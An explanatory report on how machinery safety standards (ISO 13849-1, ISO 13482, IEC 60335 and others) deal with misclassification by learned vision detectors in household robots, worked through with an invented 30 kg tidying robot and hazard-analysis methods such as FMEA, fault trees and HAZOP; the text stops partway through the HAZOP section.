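# Learned vision errors and the safety standards for household robots

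## How safety standards think about failure, and how learned vision fails

A household robot moves by itself through a home or garden and does chores. Its manufacturer designs it against safety standards, which are published documents on how to identify the ways a machine could hurt someone and reduce the risk. Most of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers wrote the core of them for factory machinery, where the main worries were broken parts and control software that departs from its specification. Many household robots now also rely on a learned detector, a vision model trained on examples to identify what is in front of the robot. Such a detector can fail even when no part is broken and the software meets its specification. For example, it can mistake a child lying on the floor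 for a cushion, or fail to detect anything there. Either error is a false negative, or miss. The opposite error, detecting something that is not there, is a false positive, or false alarm.

### Household robots and their cameras

Robot vacuum cleaners with cameras use learned vision mainly to recognise things to avoid, such as cables, shoes and pet mess. Some lawn mowers use it to tell grass from flower beds and to detect animals and people. Robots with arms need it to find the objects they have to pick up, such as socks or cups. In humanoids, learned models often turn camera images directly into movements.

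The market is large and consists mostly of simple machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37% from 2024, according to its press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer robots sold in 2024, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). These numbers cover a sample of suppliers that changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing editions. The 2025 edition put 2024 sales at about 20.1 million, but 37% growth to 34.2 million implies roughly 25 million for that year. The IFR's 2026 yearbook counted humanoids for the first time, as idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) reported. It found about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm), which their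 makers intend for commercial and professional work, not for homes.

The example throughout is an invented robot that weighs 30 kg, rolls on wheels, and has one arm for tidying up. It moves at 0.6 m/s, about half of walking pace. Its software reads a camera 10 times a second, so the robot travels 6 cm between images and processes 36,000 images in an hour of work. It operates in a home where a child may lie on the floor partly under a blanket. At full speed the robot has ½ × 30 × 0.6² = 5.4 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of flour after a 55 cm fall. This figure doesn't account for the arm, or for the injury a 30 kg robot could cause by rolling over a small hand.

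### Hazard, risk and the order of measures

Machine safety uses some words more narrowly than everyday speech does. The definitions here come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, which takes most of them from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the example robot's moving mass is a hazard even when nobody is home. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe machine can therefore still carry some risk. Someone has to decide how much is tolerable, and ISO/IEC tie that decision to the context and the current state of the art.

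ISO 12100, the basic standard on designing machines safely, fixes the order in which a designer may reduce risk:

1. Inherently safe design: remove the hazard or shrink it.
2. Safeguards: add guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain.
3. Information for use: tell users about the risk that is left.

IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, explains in its guide to machine controls that European machinery law has long contained the same order. For the example robot, a designer would first ask whether it could be lighter or slower, and whether the arm's motors could be too weak to crush a finger. The designer would then add a bumper that cuts the motors on contact and a function that stops the robot when a person is in its path. A warning in the manual would come last. The order matters because each step depends on more things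 going right than the one before. Motors too weak to crush a finger protect a two-year-old even when the camera is wrong, while a warning helps only if a parent reads it and remembers it at the right moment. The risk that remains after all these measures is called the residual risk.

A learned detector that stops the robot when it detects a person is a safeguard, so it makes sense to rely on it only for risk that safe design could not remove. That may be a good deal of risk in a robot that must be strong enough to lift things.

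### Safety functions and performance levels

Many safeguards rely on a control system to act at the right moment. Engineers call a control function a safety function if its failure would immediately increase the risk. One example is stopping the robot's wheels and arm when a person is in the way. A stop that the safety system triggers itself is called a protective stop, to distinguish it from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. A safety function includes everything from the sensor through the computer to the relay or valve that cuts the power, so its reliability depends on every part.

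ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), better known as ISO 13849-1, covers how reliable that chain has to be. Designers first estimate the risk that the safety function must deal with and use that estimate to set a required performance level (PL), graded from a to e, with e the most demanding. They then show that their design reaches that level. ISO concedes that any method of estimating the risk will give varying results, because the criteria are partly subjective.

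Each grade corresponds to a band of PFH values, where PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when it should. The bands below are from the 2006 edition of the standard, as listed in *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the industrial sensor maker Keyence. The right-hand column converts them to average times between dangerous failures.

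| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average operating time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Level d is easier to justify for a fleet of household robots than for a single one. At 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, one robot would average a million hours, or 114 years, of continuous operation per failure. Ten thousand robots that each work two hours a day run 20,000 hours daily, so the manufacturer should expect one to lose its safety function every 50 days. That failure can hurt someone only if the safety function has to act (a "demand") before anyone notices the fault. ISO 13849-1 applies only to functions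 that face frequent or continuous demands. IFA puts the boundary at one demand a year, which a robot that shares a floor with a small child will easily exceed.

Designers find the PFH more by calculation than by waiting for failures. A stop circuit with a single chain of parts, no self-test and a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years fails dangerously about 1 / (100 × 8,760) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, since a year has 8,760 hours. That rate puts it in level c. To lower the rate, the designer can add a second, parallel channel, so that one failure no longer disables the stop, or a self-test that catches a failed part before anyone needs the stop. The calculation then gets harder, because one cause can disable both channels and a fault can go unnoticed between tests. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report numbered ISO/TR 13849-3, provides formulas for one and two channels,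 with and without self-tests. The formulas use Markov models, which list the states a circuit can be in and the rates at which it moves between them.

Every input to this calculation describes parts and how they connect. None describes what the camera is looking at.

### Parts that break and mistakes in the design

The PFH covers random hardware failures, such as a solder joint cracking or a relay contact welding shut. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can measure the average failure rate over thousands of relays, which makes it possible to calculate the PFH.

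A systematic failure comes instead from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose a programmer at the robot's manufacturer writes the stop routine so that it ignores the bumper while the arm is folding. Every robot of that model then has the fault from its first day, and replacing the computer with a new one of the same kind doesn't fix it. ISO/IEC, using wording from IEC 61508, describe such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and say that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. A failure rate per hour means little here, because the routine fails every time the bumper touches something while the arm is folding and at no other time.

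Standards therefore address systematic failures by setting requirements for how engineers work. Developers write down the safety requirements, review them, follow coding rules, and test the result against the requirements. ISO 13849-1 has a clause on software, an annex on systematic failure and another on avoiding it in software design. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the IFA's current guide to the standard, likewise covers systematic failures under the qualitative requirements, separately from the chapter on quantifying how often parts fail.

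Safety standards can therefore handle more than deterministic faults. They quantify random hardware failures and control systematic ones through process. People sometimes claim otherwise, perhaps from a garbled memory of EN 954-1, the 1996 European standard on which ISO based the first edition of ISO 13849-1. IFA describes the requirements of EN 954-1 as purely deterministic. They prescribed how a control system had to be built and how it had to behave when a fault occurred, regardless of how probable the fault was. Later editions of ISO 13849-1 added probabilities and kept deterministic requirements alongside them. According to ISO/IEC, engineers worried mostly about random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and their focus shifted to systematic failures as software took over.

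### Why a miss fits neither category comfortably

Suppose the example robot rolls towards the child under the blanket. A foot and some hair are visible, but the detector outputs "blanket" and the robot keeps going.

This is not a random hardware failure, because the camera, computer and motors all work and a self-test would find nothing. A trained model with fixed parameters makes the same error on the same image every time, on this robot and on any other with the same software. A second computer running a copy of the model would make the same error too. Taking 10 images a second does not give the detector 10 independent chances, since successive images of a child lying still are nearly identical. In three seconds it can make the same mistake 30 times while the robot covers 1.8 m. Chance affects which scenes the robot meets, but the failure rate of a relay does not measure that. The electronics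 of such a stop function could be rated at level d even if the model missed one half-covered child in fifty. Whether a miss rate can be converted into a PFH is a separate problem, which arises when a manufacturer has to set a target.

Learned vision errors seem to fit better under systematic failure. They are deterministic, and only a change to the design, such as retraining the model, removes them, so they meet the literal definition. The process for preventing systematic failures does not fit, however, because it depends on a specification against which developers can check each step. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues point out the paradox that machine learning is most useful exactly where an exact specification is impossible, and give the example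 of defining a human. A manufacturer can write "report every person within two metres", but nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels are a person. In practice, they argue, the training data stand in for the specification.

If the training data leave out important cases, the model is wrong about them. ISO/IEC warn that adding more observations of common situations can steer a model away from rare ones that are just as real. For example, photographs show children standing in good light more often than children lying under blankets with one foot showing. If a model misses the child under the blanket, a reviewer can't find the line of code responsible, because no programmer decided to ignore a foot beside a blanket.

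Factory safety devices often don't need to recognize people. A light barrier stops a press when anything interrupts its beam. The example robot can't stop for every object, because its job is to drive up to objects on the floor, such as blankets, and grasp them. A machine that must treat people differently from objects has to tell them apart, so recognition becomes part of its safety function. Kurzidem and colleagues had the same problem in an industrial hall, where their safety function had to stop a robot arm for people but not for an approaching driverless transport vehicle.

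Engineers of automated cars ran into this problem earlier, and their standard, ISO 21448, has a category for it. A function has a functional insufficiency when it works as built but is not good enough for some situation. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The functional insufficiency is the car's inability to predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in the hidden area. In the living room, the insufficiency is that the detector does not reliably report people who are mostly out of sight, and the triggering condition is the blanket over the child.

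Their analysis also suggests that machine learning is not the only cause. In the car example, the specification also failed to state that the road has hidden areas which may contain people. Nolte and colleagues stress that this cause of risk does not depend on how engineers implement the system, and that much of the trouble comes from the openness of the world. The robot's problem is partly the same. If the manufacturer's operating conditions (the stated rooms, lighting, users and tasks for which it claims safety) leave out people under blankets, a hand-written detector would probably miss the child too. But filling that gap solves only part of the problem for a learned model. The manufacturer can add "people partly under textiles" to the list, collect thousands of pictures of them, and still not know which pictures of that kind the model will get wrong. Small changes in an image can sharply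 change such a model's output, so success with one blanket is weak evidence that the model will succeed with the next.

ISO/IEC keep to random and systematic failures rather than adding a third category, and extend the list of measures against systematic failures to suit machine learning. With or without a third category, conventional process controls do not suffice for a learned detector, and someone has to produce evidence of how it performs in the situations it will meet. As of early 2024, according to the same report, mature functional safety standards did not cover the use of AI, and some forbade it. Kurzidem and colleagues found that updates to the machinery standards mainly hold AI to the same requirements as ordinary software, with little guidance on how to meet them. Most of the content and examples in ISO 13849-1 are based on stationary factory machines, which is a further caveat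 for anyone building a robot that moves around a home.

### Visual errors in the strongest general models

Vision models have improved fast, but results from late 2026 suggest that misses will not soon be too rare to matter, at least in general-purpose models, which answer questions about text and pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 questions that people find easy to 18 such models. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated runs and four closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on visual perception than on text.

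The test did not include any robot's detector, and its percentages are not estimates of how often one would miss a child. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had already failed a version of it in four attempts, so errors are more frequent than in ordinary use. General models also usually answer with some randomness, which causes part of the inconsistency and is absent from a detector with fixed parameters. A robot's detector is typically much smaller and does a much narrower job, and the scores do not show whether it would do better or worse. The gap between the two ways of scoring still shows that a high average can hide a small set of situations in which a model fails repeatedly, and those situations matter most for a safety function.

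Two other benchmarks of general models indicate that different models often fail together. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed on 461 of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, before the researchers updated one of the models. Counting was worst, but the models also failed together on about a quarter of the questions that required recognising a contour, which has some bearing on detecting shapes under blankets. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and traced 53% to visual perception. In 20% of all failures, the model had misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. Where five or more models failed on the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. If robot detectors also fail together, which neither benchmark tested, a second detector from a different supplier would often miss the same half-covered child.

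## Which safety standards apply to a household robot

No single safety standard covers all household robots. Robot vacuum cleaners, robot lawn mowers and robots that fetch or tidy have separate standards, and a humanoid can come under several at once. Manufacturers therefore start by identifying the standards that apply to their product, based on what the robot is for, where it operates and who will be near it.

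### Finding the governing standard

Machinery standards come in three levels. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, set principles for all machines. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as control systems in ISO 13849-1. Type-C standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, set detailed requirements for one kind of machine. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), ISO's draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, includes the rule that a type-C standard takes precedence wherever it deviates from the more general ones.

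IEC's standards for household appliances follow a similar pattern. IEC 60335-1 contains requirements for all appliances, and a further part for each kind of appliance adds to or changes them.

A manufacturer can therefore search from the specific to the general:

1. Write down the intended use: the tasks, the places and the people who may be nearby, including a visiting toddler.
2. Look for a standard written for that kind of product, and read its exclusions as well as its title.
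3. Repeat the search for every other intended use, because a second use can bring in a second standard.
4. Turn to the type-B and type-A standards for anything the product standard leaves open.
5. Check which edition is valid and whether the country of sale has standards of its own.

| Product and use | Text to check first |
|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner for the home | IEC 60335-2-2 |
| Robot lawn mower | IEC 60335-2-107 |
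| Cleaning robot for commercial use | IEC 63327 |
| Robot that tidies, fetches or carries things in a home | ISO 13482 |
| Robot worn on the body, for non-medical use | ISO 13482 |
| Robot arm or mobile robot in a factory | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 |
| Factory robot that must balance actively | ISO 25785-1, in development |
| Toy or medical robot | Standards for toys or medical devices |

On the standards shop iTeh's sales page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the overview lists vacuuming robots and lawn mowers among the products that ISO 13482 covers. However, the scope clause of the draft excludes both if one of the IEC standards covers them. A manufacturer who relied on the overview could design a vacuum cleaner to the wrong standard.

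### ISO 13482 and its second edition

The first edition of ISO 13482, published in 2014, covered what ISO then called personal care robots. These included mobile servant robots, which move around and handle objects for people, and robots that a person wears or rides on. ISO's *Robotics*, the project proposal for the revision, gives two reasons for a new edition. The 2014 edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular robot types, because the market was at an early stage and few people had experience with real products. Its requirements also did not fully reflect what the market for robot parts could supply. The proposal does not name the parts, but safety-rated sensors are a plausible example, since manufacturers have developed many of them for factories, where machines can carry larger and more expensive sensors than home robots can.

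ISO put the draft of the second edition to a vote between August and November 2024 and registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. ISO's status page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as "in the approval phase" and as the replacement for the 2014 edition. It was still in final approval in September 2026. Until ISO publishes the second edition, the 2014 edition remains current, and a manufacturer with a product due in 2027 has to plan for both.

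ISO sells the full text, but a free preview of the 2024 draft includes the scope, the references and the table of contents. The title now refers to service robots, and the scope covers both personal and professional service. ISO removed the clauses on robots that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. Wearable robots have a detailed main clause of their own. No other robot type has a separate main clause, although the proposal was to set specific requirements for each type on the market. A robot that tidies a living room comes under the general requirements, as do stationary robots and delivery machines.

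The draft excludes:

- cleaning robots and lawn mowers that IEC 60335-2-2, IEC 60335-2-107 or IEC 63327 covers
- toys and medical devices
- industrial robots and their applications under ISO 10218
- robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, fly or move on water
- military and police robots, driverless industrial trucks, and self-driving cargo carriers that have their own IEC standard.

ISO 13482 also applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them falls within the standard's scope. A robot that is covered for one use therefore remains covered if it also vacuums.

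ISO also limits the scope of this standard primarily to human safety. Functional safety defines harm more broadly, so it would also cover injuring a cat or setting fire to a curtain. The fire would still fall within this standard's scope because it would endanger people, but the cat's injury mostly would not. A manufacturer who wants the detector to protect pets has to set that requirement without much help from the standard.

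### What the ISO 13482 draft covers on sensing and AI

The draft has a clause on environmental sensing, with separate parts for objects and for the surface the robot travels over. A detector that stops the robot for a person would come under object sensing, and one that detects the top of a staircase would come under surface sensing. Other clauses cover localisation, navigation and autonomous decisions.

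Standards also rely on normative references, which are other documents a user needs to apply the standard. The 2024 draft lists 43. Two deal directly with sensing people. IEC 61496 covers electro-sensitive protective equipment, such as light curtains and safety laser scanners, and IEC/TS 62998-1 covers safety-related sensors for protecting people. The list contains no standard on AI or machine learning, though ISO could still add one to the final edition.

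The omission does not prohibit a learned detector, but it leaves the manufacturer with the general functional safety standards in the list: ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and part 1 of IEC 61508. Any evidence that the detector recognises a child under a blanket has to come from methods not found in the draft's references.

The references also depend on assumptions about who is near the machine. ISO 13855, for example, relates the position of a safeguard to how fast parts of the human body approach it. In a footnote, ISO requires anyone using such figures to consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, especially children and elderly people. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, found the same problem when they assessed three robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. The team, which included specialists from IFA and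 the certification company TÜV SÜD, points out that most existing references for testing how well a system detects people apply to industrial settings, and so assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. Of the texts they reviewed, IEC/TS 62998-1 and ISO/IEC Guide 50 are among the few with information on children, but the draft does not list Guide 50.

### Vacuum cleaners, mowers and commercial cleaning robots

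IEC 60335-2-2 covers vacuum cleaners and IEC 60335-2-107 covers robotic battery-powered lawn mowers. A manufacturer reads each together with IEC 60335-1. The ISO 13482 draft also refers to IEC 60335-1, so the appliance rules on matters such as electric shock still apply to a tidying robot.

The mower standard addresses the danger of a moving blade in a garden where children play through sensors that detect when someone lifts or tilts the mower or when it hits an obstruction. These sensors respond to the mower's movement or to contact, so they work the same way for a child and a garden chair. A manufacturer can keep these sensors and add a camera that recognises children, which could make contact less frequent.

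IEC 60335-1 covers software in an annex on evaluating the programmable electronics that protect users. The annex lists faults, such as a memory bit stuck at one value, and measures to detect them. These measures do not detect when a vision model misclassifies a hand as a sock.

IEC 63327 is for commercial cleaning robots, such as the large floor sweepers in railway stations. Memmesheimer and colleagues say it at least acknowledges that such robots will work around large crowds. They therefore consider it a candidate for safety in public spaces, and they also consider the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 a candidate. Neither was written specifically for public spaces. A manufacturer of a home vacuum cleaner should not choose IEC 63327 just because its title sounds closer to robotics than that of IEC 60335-2-2.

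TC 61, the IEC committee for household appliance safety, writes the 60335 series and has a working group on household robots. If the group wrote a new part for robots with arms, the division between IEC and ISO standards would shift. The exclusions in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 list only the existing standards for cleaning robots and mowers.

### UL 3300 in North America

Manufacturers who sell in the United States or Canada also need to look at UL 3300, from the American standards and testing organisation UL. Its title covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, which includes talking companions for elderly people and robots that teach children to program, as well as robots that tidy.

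UL has other standards for related products, including UL 1017 for vacuum cleaners and UL 1740 for industrial robots. Its division therefore resembles the international one, with vacuum cleaners under an appliance standard, factory arms under an industrial one, and many of the robots in between under UL 3300. A manufacturer selling in both Europe and the United States can't assume that a robot that conforms to ISO 13482 also conforms to UL 3300, because the two standards come from different organisations and differ in scope.

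### Robots that have to balance

The example robot has a wheeled base and stands still when its motors lose power, but a two-legged robot may fall over. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover this hazard. It applies to mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which stay upright only while a control system keeps correcting their balance. These include robots that balance on two wheels as well as robots on legs. The project's title restricts it to industrial mobile robots, so a humanoid in a kitchen is outside its scope, even though it balances in the same way as one in a warehouse.

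The draft of ISO 13482 partly fills the gap. It sets requirements for mechanical stability, stability control, and instability while the robot travels, carries a load or collides with something. These cover service robots in general, so a humanoid maker would have to work out how they apply to a machine that is never stable without power.

Another ISO text for legged robots, *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots — Part 5*, reached the final draft stage in February 2026. It describes how to measure the locomotion of robots with two, four or more legs. It covers performance, so a good result would show that a robot walks well but not what happens if it steps on someone.

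### China's six humanoid standards

China has moved faster than ISO on standards for humanoids. In October 2026, its market regulator approved six national standards that take effect on 1 April 2027, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Five form a series of technical requirements, with a general part and four parts on perceiving the environment, making decisions and plans, controlling movement, and handling objects. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing. All six are voluntary, according to RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026).

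These standards address perception and machine decision-making more directly than the ISO 13482 draft does, and they contain numbers. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and whose centre led the drafting of the part on movement, explained several of them:

- The robot should extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy.
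- One arm should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time.
- The robot should be able to walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground with no load.
- Near people, the recommended maximum speed is 0.5 m/s.

The 95% figure measures capability and would make a poor safety requirement. Accuracy counts all correct answers together, so it depends on what is in the test. If one test image in twenty shows a person, a detector that never reports anyone reaches 95% accuracy while missing every person. E Lei described the figures as minimums that the drafters settled on in discussions with established companies, start-ups and users. A main purpose of the standards is to make products comparable.

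The speed limit contributes more directly to safety. Beijing Daily calls it a safety red line, although it also describes the figure as a recommendation. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s has a quarter of the energy it has at 1 m/s. But a limit that applies only near people depends on the robot detecting them. If the detector misses the child under the blanket, the robot may keep going at 1 m/s. A manufacturer can remove this dependence by limiting the robot to 0.5 m/s everywhere in the home, but the robot will then work more slowly.

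China is planning more standards. Zhou Yuan of the news agency Xinhua (2026), in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*, reported that a draft plan from the industry ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 and covers safety governance. The plan includes requirements for humanoids working in structured and semi-structured industrial settings, which are more predictable than a home with toys on the floor.

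### A vacuum cleaner with a camera

The first of three cases is a household robot vacuum cleaner that uses its camera to avoid objects on the floor. IEC 60335-1 and IEC 60335-2-2 govern it, and the ISO 13482 draft excludes it.

The learned detector causes little difficulty as long as nobody's safety depends on it. A light, slow vacuum cleaner with a bumper does little damage when it touches a hand, even if it doesn't recognise the hand. If the camera misses a shoe, the shoe gets scuffed. But if the manufacturer makes the vacuum cleaner heavier or faster and argues that the camera will keep it away from children, the camera becomes part of a protective function. The appliance standard's list of electronic faults does not cover the camera's most likely error.

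Adding a task can also change which standards apply. Suppose the manufacturer adds an arm that picks up socks before the robot vacuums. Tidying is a service task that the two appliance standards for vacuum cleaners and mowers do not cover. ISO 13482 would seem to cover the whole robot under the draft's rule on multiple intended uses. IEC 60335-2-2 would still apply to the vacuum cleaner, so the manufacturer would have to satisfy both standards and resolve any conflicts between them.

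### The 30 kg tidying robot

ISO 13482 covers the example robot, as a mobile servant robot in the 2014 edition and as a mobile service robot in personal use in the draft. Its speed of 0.6 m/s (about 2.2 km/h) is far below the 20 km/h limit, and none of the other exclusions applies. In North America, the manufacturer would also use UL 3300. The Chinese humanoid standards are not written for a robot with a wheeled base and one arm.

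The robot therefore clearly falls under the draft standard, which covers both object sensing and collision. The gap is in the draft's guidance for the detector that has to tell a blanket from the child under it. The draft's references include standards on protective sensors and the reliability of control systems, but none on choosing training images or showing that a trained model has learned what a half-covered child looks like.

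### A humanoid for home and factory

The third robot is a two-legged humanoid that its maker sells to both families and factories. ISO 13482 applies because the robot is used in homes, and under the rule on multiple uses it still applies even though the robot is also used in factories. For factory use, the maker also needs the industrial standards, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2. DIN's *Robotics* (2024), a project page from the German standards institute, describes these as covering only robots in industrial environments, with ISO 13482 as their complement.

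The two sets of standards divide safety work differently. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) treats the robot covered by ISO 10218-1 as partly completed machinery and sets out how to integrate it into a particular application, from design and commissioning to disposal. In a factory, an integrator can look at the site and then fence off an area or change a route, whereas a family takes the robot out of its box and switches it on. A household humanoid therefore has to arrive with the protection an integrator would have added, and more of that protection may depend on the detector.

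ISO is drafting ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is to contain requirements common to service and industrial robots. The text, at the working draft stage in April 2026, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, and assumes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. But its scope excludes industrial robots that the ISO 10218 series covers and service robots that ISO 13482 covers. As drafted, it would therefore not settle which rules take precedence for a humanoid that both ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already cover.

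Balance is the largest gap in the standards for this robot. Once ISO publishes ISO 25785-1, the maker will have dedicated requirements for a balancing robot in a factory, but only the general stability clauses of ISO 13482 for the same robot in a home. Balance also affects how the robot can safely respond when it detects a person. A wheeled robot that stops for a false alarm loses a few seconds, but a humanoid that cuts its power whenever it detects a person could fall on them, even if the detection is correct.

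## Putting misclassification into the hazard analysis

After identifying the standards that apply, the manufacturer analyses the hazards. For the 30 kg tidying robot, ISO 12100 provides the method and ISO 13482 lists the hazards typical of service robots. The manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine, which include its intended uses, foreseeable misuse and the people who may be nearby. It then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, and decides whether that risk needs reducing. If it does, the manufacturer adds a protective measure and repeats the analysis, since a new measure can bring new hazards.

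### Where a wrong identification belongs

A child within reach of the robot's moving arm is in what ISO 12100 calls a hazardous situation. A hazardous event, such as the gripper closing on the child's hand, then leads to harm. Misclassification belongs in the analysis as a cause of the hazardous event. For example, the gripper may close because the detector has labeled the hand "sock".

Under ISO 12100, the manufacturer estimates the probability of harm from how long people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. The detector's errors mainly affect the likelihood of the event, while exposure and avoidance depend largely on the household. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has its own clauses on determining severity, probability and the possibility of avoidance, and a mandatory annex that sets performance requirements for safety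 functions.

Annex A of the draft is a seven-page list of significant hazards for service robots. ISO labels it informative, which means guidance, but the scope clause uses it to define which hazards the standard covers. According to the introduction, the hazards also depend on the application and on how closely people interact with the robot, so a manufacturer cannot just work through the list. In a consumer brochure on ISO 13482, BSI, the British standards body, tells manufacturers to assess hazards such as battery charging, exposure to water and dust, falling over, navigational errors, and "incorrect robotic autonomous decisions and actions". Such a list includes wrong decisions, but it does not help manufacturers find the scenes in which the camera will cause one.

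### The clause on autonomous decisions and actions

Both editions of ISO 13482 have a clause on wrong decisions. In the 2014 edition it is clause 5.12, "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", according to the table of contents published by the Finnish standards association SFS. In the draft it is clause 4.12. It takes up less than two pages, follows ISO 12100's order of measures, and ends with verification and validation.

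ISO (2019) explains the reasoning behind the clause in its application guide, ISO/TR 23482-2, which gives tidying up as an example of autonomous operation. The manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does by itself. A user who operates the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. The manufacturer therefore has to judge which decisions the robot can make alone without an unacceptable risk of harm.

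This duty concerns the consequences of a wrong identification more than the error itself. A robot that puts a red sock in the basket for blue ones has made an incorrect decision but endangered nobody. If a robot could grip a hand that its detector labelled "sock", the manufacturer must make that outcome either sufficiently improbable or sufficiently harmless. According to BSI, a companion report to the 2014 edition, *ISO/TR 23482-1*, describes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions, and manufacturers choose which of these guidelines to apply based on the robot's design.

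The 2019 guide justifies the manufacturer's full responsibility by noting that robots then made only simple decisions. A manufacturer can go through a few simple decisions one by one, but this is much harder for a humanoid in which a learned model turns images directly into movements, because nobody has listed its decisions. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems suggests first defining how the system interacts with its environment, then analysing its decisions, and only then identifying hazardous scenarios.

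### What FMEA and fault trees do with a detector

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. For each one, the analyst records how it can fail, why, what effect the failure has, and how it would be detected. A camera's connector is easy to analyze because its failure is simple and familiar. Vibration works the plug loose and the image goes black, which the software detects at once. A locking plug prevents the loosening, and the analyst can take a failure rate from experience with thousands of similar plugs.

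In the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the row for the learned detector lists the failure mode as "does not report a person" and the effect as "robot keeps moving". The obvious cause to enter is "model wrong", but that only repeats the failure mode, and the matching remedy, "improve the model", gives an engineer nothing specific to do. Many analysts also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. With severity 9 and difficulty 8, a frequency score of 2 gives 144 and a score of 6 gives 432, and nothing in the FMEA shows which frequency score is right.

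A fault tree works backwards from the accident. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. "Robot hits a person" could have three causes under an OR gate: a welded relay, a failed brake and a missed person. The relay has a measurable failure rate per hour, but the detector has no such rate of its own, because how often it misses a person also depends on the home. The same detector may miss a child every month in a home where a toddler plays under blankets, and never in a home without children.

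AND gates can make the risk look much lower than it is. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second detector, and each of the two misses one half-covered child in fifty. Multiplying the probabilities gives a combined miss rate of one in 2,500, but if both detectors miss the same children, the combined rate is still one in fifty.

Robotics researchers see similar limits. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) considers fault trees and FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by criticality, better suited to later stages of development and to questions of reliability. Both methods remain appropriate for the robot's relays, cables and computers. But a manufacturer who uses only these methods ends up with one box labelled "detector wrong", with no cause to remove and no defensible estimate of how often the error will happen.

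### Guide words for people and robots

Engineers in the process industries developed HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) in the 1970s. A team combines something the design intends, such as a temperature, with guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse", and discusses what each deviation would lead to. The analysis therefore doesn't depend on whether any part has failed.

HAZOP works only if the team knows what to apply the guide words to. Guiochet's answer is to describe the robot in UML, a standard notation for drawing systems and how they are used:

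1. Describe each task as a use case, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it.
2. Draw the sequence of actions between person and robot, and the robot's operating modes.
3. Combine each condition, action and mode change with each guide word.
4. For every plausible deviation, record the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further measures.

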